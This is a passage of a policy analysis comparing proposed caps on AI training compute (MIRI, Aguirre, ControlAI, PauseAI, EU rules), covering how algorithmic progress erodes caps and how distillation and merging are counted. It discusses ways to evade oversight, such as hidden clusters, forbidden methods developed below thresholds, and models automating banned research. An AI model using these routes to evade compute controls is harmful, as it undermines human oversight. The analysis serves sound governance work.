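If the whole site works on one problem, whether it exceeds the cap depends on how its computation is measured. Aguirre's definition counts the operations the chips actually perform. Chips often run at low utilisation when they generate text, and at 10% the site would perform about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is under the cap. At 40% it would perform 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, almost three times the cap. His shortcut uses the speed of the whole cluster. If inspectors took that to mean peak speed, the site would be over the cap in both cases.

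The cap would therefore restrict very few services in use today, perhaps none. It would matter for a company that wanted to use most of a giant data centre to run a single team of AI agents on a shared task, which is close to what Aguirre fears. The supply of chips for such a team is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google's specialised AI chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. That is enough for about twenty systems running at the maximum speed the cap allows.

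New Carlisle is almost 70 times over ControlAI's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, even if every chip is answering somebody's homework question.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how those numbers will grow by the end of 2028.

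| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that the world would devote to AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one:

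(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% on training models for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

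The growth rate is the weakest part of the forecast because the 3-to-1 weighting is subjective, as Kumar and Manning say. Later data support the lower figure, which was based on the assumption that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a rising share of it in use. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An error in the other direction comes from the forecast's database, which includes only notable models and so misses some that would count.

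The forecast is hard to compare with the count so far. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the median forecast for 2028, and another 22 that might belong there. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The list is well over a year old, and any newer count would be too low because, as Ritchie notes, half of all notable models have no compute estimate.

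The 10^26 FLOP threshold has a second forecast, from Epoch AI, which projected about 30 models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To grow from 30 to Kumar and Manning's median of 81, the count would have to rise by about 25 models a year in 2027 and 2028, so the two forecasts are roughly compatible.

These numbers matter most for ControlAI's plan, under which a regulator would have to examine each planned training run above 10^25 FLOP. An increase from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 means about 38 new models a year worldwide, which a well-staffed agency could handle. PauseAI's ban starts at the same threshold and would prevent nearly all of those runs.

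Inspectors would have more to do under MIRI's proposal, because it requires approval starting at 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI had found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by 2024, up from 11 in 2020, and later warned in its projections that the true number could easily be four times higher than its count of notable models. Many of the open-weight models in that group took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which is within the range where the proposal requires approval. Inspectors would also have to review every run between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which a university group can afford and which Epoch AI's count of large models doesn't include.

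## Whether a fixed cap stays safe as algorithms improve

A cap fixed in FLOP weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. How long it stays safe depends on how much compute a dangerous system would need with current methods, which nobody knows, and on how fast that amount falls. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates of that rate from threefold to 60-fold a year. At threefold, it would be almost six years before a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match the largest runs of 2025. At 60-fold, it would be eighteen months.

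### The threefold estimate

The lowest of those estimates, which MIRI cited when it explained its thresholds, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted an equation that separates the effect of size from the effect of better methods. In simplified form, it is:

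error ≈ A / (parameters × g^t)^α + B / (tokens × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and the values of the other letters come from the fit. Each year of algorithmic progress reduces the error of a model of a given size as much as multiplying its parameters by g and its training tokens by h would. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the compute needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of g × h each year.

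In the paper's preferred version of the equation, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the range as roughly two- to sixfold.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals about two years of average algorithmic progress. If someone made a discovery of that size just after MIRI's treaty began, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that previously needed 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3.

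The study covers only the first large training run, so it leaves out gains from post-training. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data. Another weakness is that it assumes every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

### Faster estimates

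Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress on practical tests instead of text prediction. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same methods within each generation. They attributed the industry's remaining improvement to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year, but the three Llama generations give fivefold, fourfold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

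*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) uses a simpler method. Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, picked a benchmark score, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them. Across a dozen or so scores, with models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

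The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which one critic took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also noted that newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, but still thought threefold a year was too low. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 65 in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the critic predicted that a year later someone would match it with around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13 times less. MIRI's treaty would have banned DeepSeek's run but would have let inspectors approve the smaller one.

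Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but gave a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction, without post-training | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
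| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | ability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | cheapest model to reach a given score | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | one researcher's judgement, with post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress remain low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

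The estimates disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. The studies by Ho and colleagues come closer to measuring how fast the best models would improve if compute stayed the same. Catch-up is probably faster, because later developers know what is possible and can learn from the outputs of stronger models. It matters more for MIRI's cap, which is far below the largest existing runs. The rate of improvement at fixed compute matters more for Aguirre's and ControlAI's limits, because under a worldwide cap of 10^27 FLOP, set above every existing run, there would be no larger model to copy.

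The price of running a finished model, which none of these figures measures, has fallen at a faster rate than most of them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Better chips and competition between companies also lower prices, however. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after removing those two effects. Lower prices let people run more copies of a model, but they don't by themselves let developers train a more capable model within a training cap.

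### Whether a cap slows progress by itself

A cap might weaken more slowly than past trends imply, because some inventions save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25. Developers get the extra benefit only if they keep making their runs bigger, which a cap would prevent.

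Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every model size they tried. But the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

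Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar finding for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B, but the most helpful innovations work best in large training runs.

This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the experiments were very small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their results to runs of 10^23 FLOP. A run at MIRI's cap would use ten times as much compute, so its developer could already benefit from the transformer's advantage at scale. Anson Ho also suspects that most recent progress came from better data, which might keep improving under a cap. Ho calculates that the experiments imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, so a twofold rate is a reasonable low case for a world with a cap.

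### How fast each cap erodes

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at cap C does the work of C × r^t. The time it takes to match a larger run is therefore:

t = log(larger run / C) / log(r)

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses 500 times the compute that a 10^24 FLOP cap allows. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a run at the cap would match the larger run after log 500 / log 3, or 5.7 years. At tenfold a year, it would take 2.7 years. Both periods start when the larger run took place. The usual example of a run that size is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so the dates are early 2031 and spring 2028.

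A cap of 10^27 FLOP already allows a run twice as large as Grok 4's, so a legal run could match Grok 4 without any algorithmic progress. After the same 5.7 or 2.7 years, the largest legal run would match a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP using the original methods, which is more than 500 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^24 run matches one of 5 × 10^26 after | After three years, a 10^27 run matches one of | To hold capability steady, a 10^27 cap must fall to 10^24 after |
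|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9.0 years | 8 × 10^27 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 × 10^28 | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 10^30 | 3 years |
| 20-fold | 2.1 years | 8 × 10^30 | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 × 10^32 | 1.7 years |

At tenfold a year, the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's cap and MIRI's equals three years of algorithmic progress. The largest figures in the table are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues (2024) extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain over nine years but did not observe one that large, and they warn against assuming that a very small run can match a very large one.

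### What longer reasoning adds

OpenAI's o1 shows how far a model can improve with little extra training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, based on how benchmark scores rose with training compute in earlier GPT models. The estimate was about nine times as much on a test of graduate-level science questions, and around ten times as much across several models and tests. Yet OpenAI probably spent less than 20% more compute on training its reasoning models than on the models they came from. Evidence from Anthropic's Claude models suggests that the gain came about equally from the extra training and from letting the models reason for longer.

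A training cap counts the extra training for reasoning, but that training takes comparatively little compute. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could use 8.3 × 10^23 on the first run and up to a fifth of that amount on reasoning training. On the tests where reasoning helps most, the result might equal a model trained without it on about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's separate limit on post-training older models would allow extra training of a fifth only for a model that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP or less to train.

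Letting a model reason for longer adds nothing to its training total. Of the four plans, only Aguirre's counts the compute used to produce an answer towards the same limit as training compute. Barnett notes that if a model needed a great deal of compute to reason its way to dangerous results, only a large cluster could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching large clusters. Those inspections would help less with a model that is dangerous after a few minutes of reasoning on a single server.

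Reasoning brought no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and the biggest gains were in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. The tenfold gain was also a single jump, not a yearly rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training as a whole adds a further threefold improvement a year. Multiplying this by the threefold rate for the main training run gives ninefold a year, close to Anson Ho's best guess, but Anthropic hasn't published the basis for its estimate.

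### MIRI's research ban

MIRI wants to stop the algorithmic improvement itself. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews, whistleblowers and the whitelist of permitted techniques.

The ban would have to be very effective for MIRI's cap to last as long as it wants. To keep a 10^24 FLOP run from matching one of 5 × 10^26 for 20 years, progress could average no more than 36% a year:

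500^(1/20) ≈ 1.36

Even in the table's low case, algorithms improve by 100% each year. If the ban slowed improvement from tenfold to threefold a year, it would add only three years.

Barnett thinks enforcement might work because few people can advance the leading methods, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would risk discovery. But researchers could move to a country outside the treaty, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. The whitelist has a narrower gap because inspectors apply it only to runs they know about. Someone could develop a forbidden method in runs below 10^22 FLOP, then use it on a hidden cluster.

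Better data would be harder to ban than better algorithms. AI companies spend billions of dollars on improving data, and much of the work, such as removing poor text or writing practice problems, resembles ordinary publishing or software development. MIRI says its treaty would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent".

Barnett nevertheless concludes that a government would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The figures on how quickly better algorithms erode a cap support that conclusion for any cap the government can't keep lowering.

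### PauseAI's limits on publication and hardware

PauseAI would restrict the publication of more efficient algorithms and limit advances in hardware. Restricting publication would make it harder for developers with small budgets to catch up, because they could no longer copy methods from papers. It wouldn't stop a company from using its own discoveries. The leading companies, which are the most able to build a dangerous model, already keep many of their discoveries secret, so the restriction would affect them least.

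Limiting hardware would change the cost of the FLOP a dangerous model needs, but not the number. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Combined with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed, this cuts the cost of a given ability about 15-fold a year. If governments froze chip technology, the cost would still fall tenfold a year.

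### Caps that governments can lower

Aguirre and ControlAI rely on an authority that can change the thresholds. This approach avoids policing research, but the authority would have to act often. To hold capability steady, it would need to lower the cap by about 9% a month if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, and by 17% a month if it fell tenfold. If the authority reviewed the cap twice a year, as Erben and colleagues recommend for notification thresholds, the cap would loosen by a factor of 1.7 or 3.2 between reviews. MIRI's treaty also allows changes, but if its members waited for the conference held every three years, the cap would loosen by a factor of 27 or 1,000.

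A law could instead lower the cap automatically each year unless the authority decided otherwise, so that delay would tighten the rule. Neither plan includes such a schedule. If the cap fell at the 2.5-fold annual rate of algorithmic improvement that Aguirre cites for image recognition, it would drop from 10^27 FLOP to about 10^25 in five years.

Lowering a cap works only for a limited time. If MIRI's cap fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after two years; if it fell threefold a year, it would get there in a little over four. A cap that low would forbid training that a university group can do in a week on 16 chips. Barnett describes an end point where someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, at which point limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

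### Who could measure the change in time

Epoch AI is the outside organization most likely to notice a change, because it keeps the main public records of training compute and benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale of AI ability could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulations with realistic noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so they recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

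If the annual fall in required compute went from tenfold to a hundredfold, which is twice the pace on a logarithmic scale, a cap would weaken by a factor of 3.2 in the three months before the alarm. An authority that acted on every alarm would also tighten the cap many times for no reason. When the researchers applied the method to real data, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just under the twofold change that would have counted as a detection.

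Missing data would make the real task harder than the simulation. To measure efficiency, an analyst needs a model's score and its training compute, and the leading companies rarely publish the compute. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

The technical body MIRI proposes would have the models from legal training runs and their FLOP counts. It could train the same model design once a year with the best permitted methods and measure how much the result had improved. These tests wouldn't detect progress from illegal research.

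### Whether existing models are already dangerous

In November 2025, MIRI judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense relevant to its treaty. If that was right, 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough to build a dangerous system with 2025 methods, so MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP had a 500-fold margin. If GPT-6 Astra isn't dangerous either, the margin with 2026 methods is about 900-fold. That would last about six years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, or three years if it improved tenfold a year. The same evidence doesn't establish any margin for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because nobody has experience with models much larger than Astra.

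The margin disappears if a model that the treaty lets people keep is already dangerous. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes any system that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Research on algorithms is largely ordinary intellectual work, and in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expected AI to automate such work relatively early. Models that could do this research would also undermine a ban on it, because interviewing human researchers wouldn't reveal what the models had found.

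Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors to Codex added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But finding better training methods takes good ideas and large experiments as well as faster coding.

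Other work suggests that even full automation might not cause runaway progress. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back millions of AI researchers. A cap on training would hold these researchers back further if the most valuable inventions depend on scale. In August 2026, Barnett still treated existing systems as safe enough to keep running.

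The evidence doesn't show that today's models could find better training methods fast enough to defeat a cap, but it no longer supports assuming that they can't. Besides capping training compute, a treaty signed now would need to monitor what the strongest existing models are doing. Anson Ho roughly estimates a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At that rate, after six and a half months, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

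## Counting rules for split, combined and distilled training

A cap on training compute needs a rule for which computations count toward a model's total. Developers can split one training run across several sites, merge separately trained models into one, or train a model on the outputs of another. In the last technique, called distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student.

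In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a student model may need little compute. It fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1, and they became much better at mathematics. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would take only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, even assuming 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so including the teacher's compute raises the student's total more than a thousandfold.

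Producing training data can also take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the total.

The choice of counting rules mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act. At the time, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first large training run made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic (AI-generated) data, and current rules often leave out the compute these methods use.

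### Aguirre's causal history

Aguirre gives the broadest rule of the four plans in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. His method starts with one output, such as a chatbot's answer, and works backwards:

1. The auditor lists every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Aguirre calls this list the "compute causal graph". It covers running the model, training it and preparing its data.
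2. If another AI model produced any of the inputs, the auditor adds the computation behind that model, then checks that model's inputs in the same way.
3. The auditor stops wherever a person made a significant change to the input.
4. The sum is the output's total compute. Applying the same steps to the model itself, instead of to one of its answers, gives its training compute.

The auditor counts any earlier computation that could physically have affected the result, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

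For a fine-tuned model, total training compute includes the original training, the fine-tuning and preparing the new data. For a distilled model, it includes training both the teacher and the student. Because the method lists individual computations, a computation that influenced a model by two routes should count only once.

A count this broad can give a small model a very large total. Suppose a company uses GPT-6 Astra to label 10,000 emails as spam or not, then trains a small filter on the labels. The filter's total would include Astra's 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company would have to report it under Aguirre's plan. If Grok 4 had labelled some of the emails too, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the plan would ban the filter.

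Ordinary web text raises the same problem, because some of it now comes from chatbots. Aguirre says the usual published total is enough for a model trained on human-created data, but few developers could prove that billions of web pages contain no AI output. The method needs an exemption for small amounts of AI output, and Aguirre doesn't propose one.

The role of human judgement is also unclear. Suppose a developer trains 100 trial models with 10^24 FLOP each and keeps the best. If a researcher chooses the model, the discarded trials don't count and the total is 10^24. If software chooses it by test score, every discarded trial could have changed the choice, so the total is 10^26. Researchers usually look at test scores too, and Aguirre doesn't specify how much thought a person has to add. He also doesn't say how much of a text someone must rewrite for the change to be significant.

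### A cut-off by date

An earlier proposal also traced a model's causal history, but used a date as the cut-off. It set two thresholds on the size of the compute graph. Inspectors would have to supervise any run above the lower threshold as it happened. Nobody could train above the higher one unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety measures convincing and the representatives of every participating country agreed.

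The compute count went back to September 2021 and included base models and any model that might have produced training data. A developer who started from randomly initialized weights and used only data that provably existed before that date would have no other model's compute to count. Web text from before then contains little AI writing, because OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year later.

An inspector can check a date more easily than they can judge how significant someone's editing was. But a developer who wants recent news or medical research loses the exemption and has to trace where each text came from. The proposal also had no equivalent of Aguirre's human cut-off, so having a person rewrite a chatbot's text would not remove the chatbot from the count.

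### MIRI's definitions of a run and a cluster

MIRI's treaty limits each training run and does not trace which earlier models a model came from. Scher and colleagues define a run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other search and learning methods. The definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, and large searches for the best settings if they update parameters.

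This definition doesn't add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The compute used to generate the training data probably doesn't count either, because generating text with a finished model doesn't optimise any parameters. Compute used to generate data through self-play probably does count, because the model produces that data within the process that trains it.

Other parts of the treaty partly make up for this. A new teacher would have to stay below 10^24 FLOP. For any student trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all the training data and use only whitelisted techniques. The technical body could therefore refuse to approve training on the outputs of powerful older models. There would be no such check below 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would have been below that level.

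The treaty also leaves unclear when one run ends and another begins. If a company further trains an older model in January and again in June, it has arguably done two runs, each with its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want the limit to prevent large modifications to older models, and applying it to the total post-training of each model would do that better.

Under the treaty's separate test for a cluster, chips are counted together if they share a site, a fast network or a task. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for a fast network at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary owners would not create a cluster by accident. Their examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips.

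The shared-task test has no minimum connection speed, so it also covers distant servers on slow links. The bans on dispersing and rotating chips address the same concern. Owners of smaller groups of chips would not have to register them, but still could not use them for prohibited training.

### ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI's brief for governments gives no rule for counting compute from teacher models, synthetic data or model merging. Its separate ban on AI that improves or develops other AI could matter more than any counting rule. A teacher model that generates training data for a student model helps develop another AI system, so a broad reading of the ban would forbid distillation at any amount of compute, even to make a spam filter. A narrower reading would allow distillation and leave the regulator to decide how to count the compute.

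PauseAI refers only to FLOP "used for training". When a small model (the student) learns from a large one (the teacher), a regulator could reasonably count the FLOP used to train the student alone or both models together. PauseAI relies on its third condition, expected capability, to cover such a student. It also gives decentralised training as an example of the innovations that might justify limits on publishing algorithms.

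### European and industry rules

The European Commission (2025) has published detailed counting rules to help companies work out whether the AI Act's duties apply to them. Under these rules, a company should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with Aguirre's method, the recommendations of Erben and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out the industry's approach.

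| Computation | Aguirre | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | counts | excluded | excluded if the teacher no longer changes | no rule |
| Producing private synthetic data | counts | counts | excluded if other models could reuse the data | no rule |
| Producing public synthetic data | counts, unless a person significantly changed the data | excluded | excluded if other models could reuse the data | no rule |
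| Discarded trial models | excluded if a person discarded them | excluded if only people learned from them | excluded | excluded |
| Training models that are later merged | counts | counts | counts, with any shared base counted once | counts if the merged model has further training |

The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because companies may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. For private synthetic data, it counts the compute used to generate every sample, including those a company discards. If a model generates 100 examples and the company trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

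Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, partly so that a company that produces its own data is not at a disadvantage to one that buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would, however, count the compute used to run the teacher model when it supplies "soft labels", which are its probabilities for each possible next token, instead of finished text.

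Some proposals would not count the compute used to train the teacher model, because nobody can reliably measure how much of it improved the student. A company may also have used another firm's model through an online service without knowing how much compute went into training it. These are good reasons to keep a reporting rule simple, but weaker reasons to allow the same exclusion under a hard cap, where a developer could use it to build a prohibited level of capability.

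The Commission's rules on fine-tuning depend on who does it. If the original developer continues training, the law treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the original total. Another company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model that poses systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

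The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning would not reach. Some very consequential training would also fall below it. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into R1 with about a quarter of V3's original compute, so a different company doing the same work would have stayed under the one-third limit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, would leave discarded versions out of the compute total because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. If several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, it wants the developer to report only the best version in a given period, such as six months.

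*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the forum as representing industry interests, and would instead count all the compute a project uses. That total is easier to check against a data centre's records, because nobody has to decide which experiments influenced the final model. But a cap based on this total would penalise a developer for running more experiments, including safety experiments.

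### One teacher and one student

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 3 × 10^26. The teacher uses a trillion parameters at a time and writes 10 trillion tokens of the student's training data, which the company keeps private. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the data costs:

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

| Rule | Student's total (FLOP) | Consequence for the student |
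|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 1.12 × 10^27 | prohibited |
| ControlAI, counting only the student's run | 3 × 10^26 | licence |
| PauseAI, counting only the student's run | 3 × 10^26 | prohibited |
| MIRI | 3 × 10^26 | prohibited |
| European Commission | 3.2 × 10^26 | notification |
| Erben and colleagues, finished text | 3 × 10^26 | notification |
| Erben and colleagues, soft labels | 3.2 × 10^26 | notification |
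| Frontier Model Forum | 3 × 10^26 | none, as its method is voluntary |

The proposal with the 2021 cut-off would also count both models and the data, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^27 before any adjustment for number format.

If ControlAI's regulator used Aguirre's counting method, it would have to refuse the licence. But the student model exceeds the cap by only 12%, and the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A government would need more accurate records to enforce a cap in a case this close.

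MIRI and PauseAI would forbid the student whichever counting method they used, so smaller models test their rules better. With a thousandth of the compute, training the teacher takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10^23. The total of 1.1 × 10^24 exceeds MIRI's cap of 10^24, but the treaty counts the two runs separately, so inspectors could approve both.

The equivalent test for PauseAI's proposal is a teacher model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a student trained with 3 × 10^24. Their combined compute exceeds PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP, but neither model exceeds it alone. The capability condition would probably stop both models anyway, since DeepSeek-V3 exceeded PauseAI's exam score threshold with about as much compute as the student.

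If a second company instead spent the 3 × 10^26 FLOP on further training of the original teacher, it would take on a developer's duties under the Commission's one-third rule, because this is 37.5% of the teacher's compute. Aguirre's total would still be above 10^27 FLOP. He treats further training and distillation alike, whereas the Commission counts the teacher's compute only if the new model includes the teacher's parameters.

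Aguirre's sum probably overstates the danger of a single student. A student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to be much more capable than the teacher, which is legal in this example. A government could instead use the larger of the two totals, 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and allow both models.

The case for adding up all the compute is stronger for a long line of models. Suppose each new model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP and learns from the one before it. Under Aguirre's method, the fourth model has a total of at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and is illegal. Under a rule that used only the largest total, the line could continue indefinitely, even if each model improved on its teacher. Aguirre's method sets one fixed compute limit for a family of models, after which the developer has to start again from human data.

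### Merging models that are each under the cap

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computation. Suppose a company has three models of 4 × 10^26 FLOP each. If it trained all three separately from the start, the merged model's total is:

3 × 4 × 10^26 = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre would prohibit the merged model, even though each of the three models combined in it was legal. The Commission would calculate the same total, as would Erben and colleagues.

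Developers more often merge models that began as copies of a common base. If the base took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the company then spent 10^26 on specialising each copy, the three models still have totals of 4 × 10^26 each. But the base should count only once:

3 × 10^26 + 3 × 10^26 = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is well below 10^27. Erben and colleagues recommend this calculation, and it follows from Aguirre's definition. The Commission requires companies to include the compute behind the combined parameters but doesn't specify how to treat a shared base.

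When a developer combines the original models into a new mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would instead count only the compute of the largest original, here 4 × 10^26 FLOP, because they think that combining existing abilities does not necessarily create new ones. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP when combined, not 10^26. They concede that regulators might have to change the rule if companies used it to hide computation. The Commission did not adopt this rule and counts the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

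The Frontier Model Forum would count all the computation if a company trained a merged model further as a single system. Its rule does not clearly cover models that are simply averaged with no further training.

MIRI's definition has a similar gap, because it is doubtful that averaging "optimizes" parameters. Three models trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP each could be approved separately, and the treaty has no rule for adding up their compute after a merger. The inspectors would at least know about all three models, and any substantial training of the merged model would also need their approval.

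The gap for mergers is probably less serious than the one for distillation. Erben and colleagues report that merging usually brings diminishing returns, so a model merged from three others is far less than three times as capable. It would still be sensible for a hard cap to count all the distinct computation, since developers would lose little.

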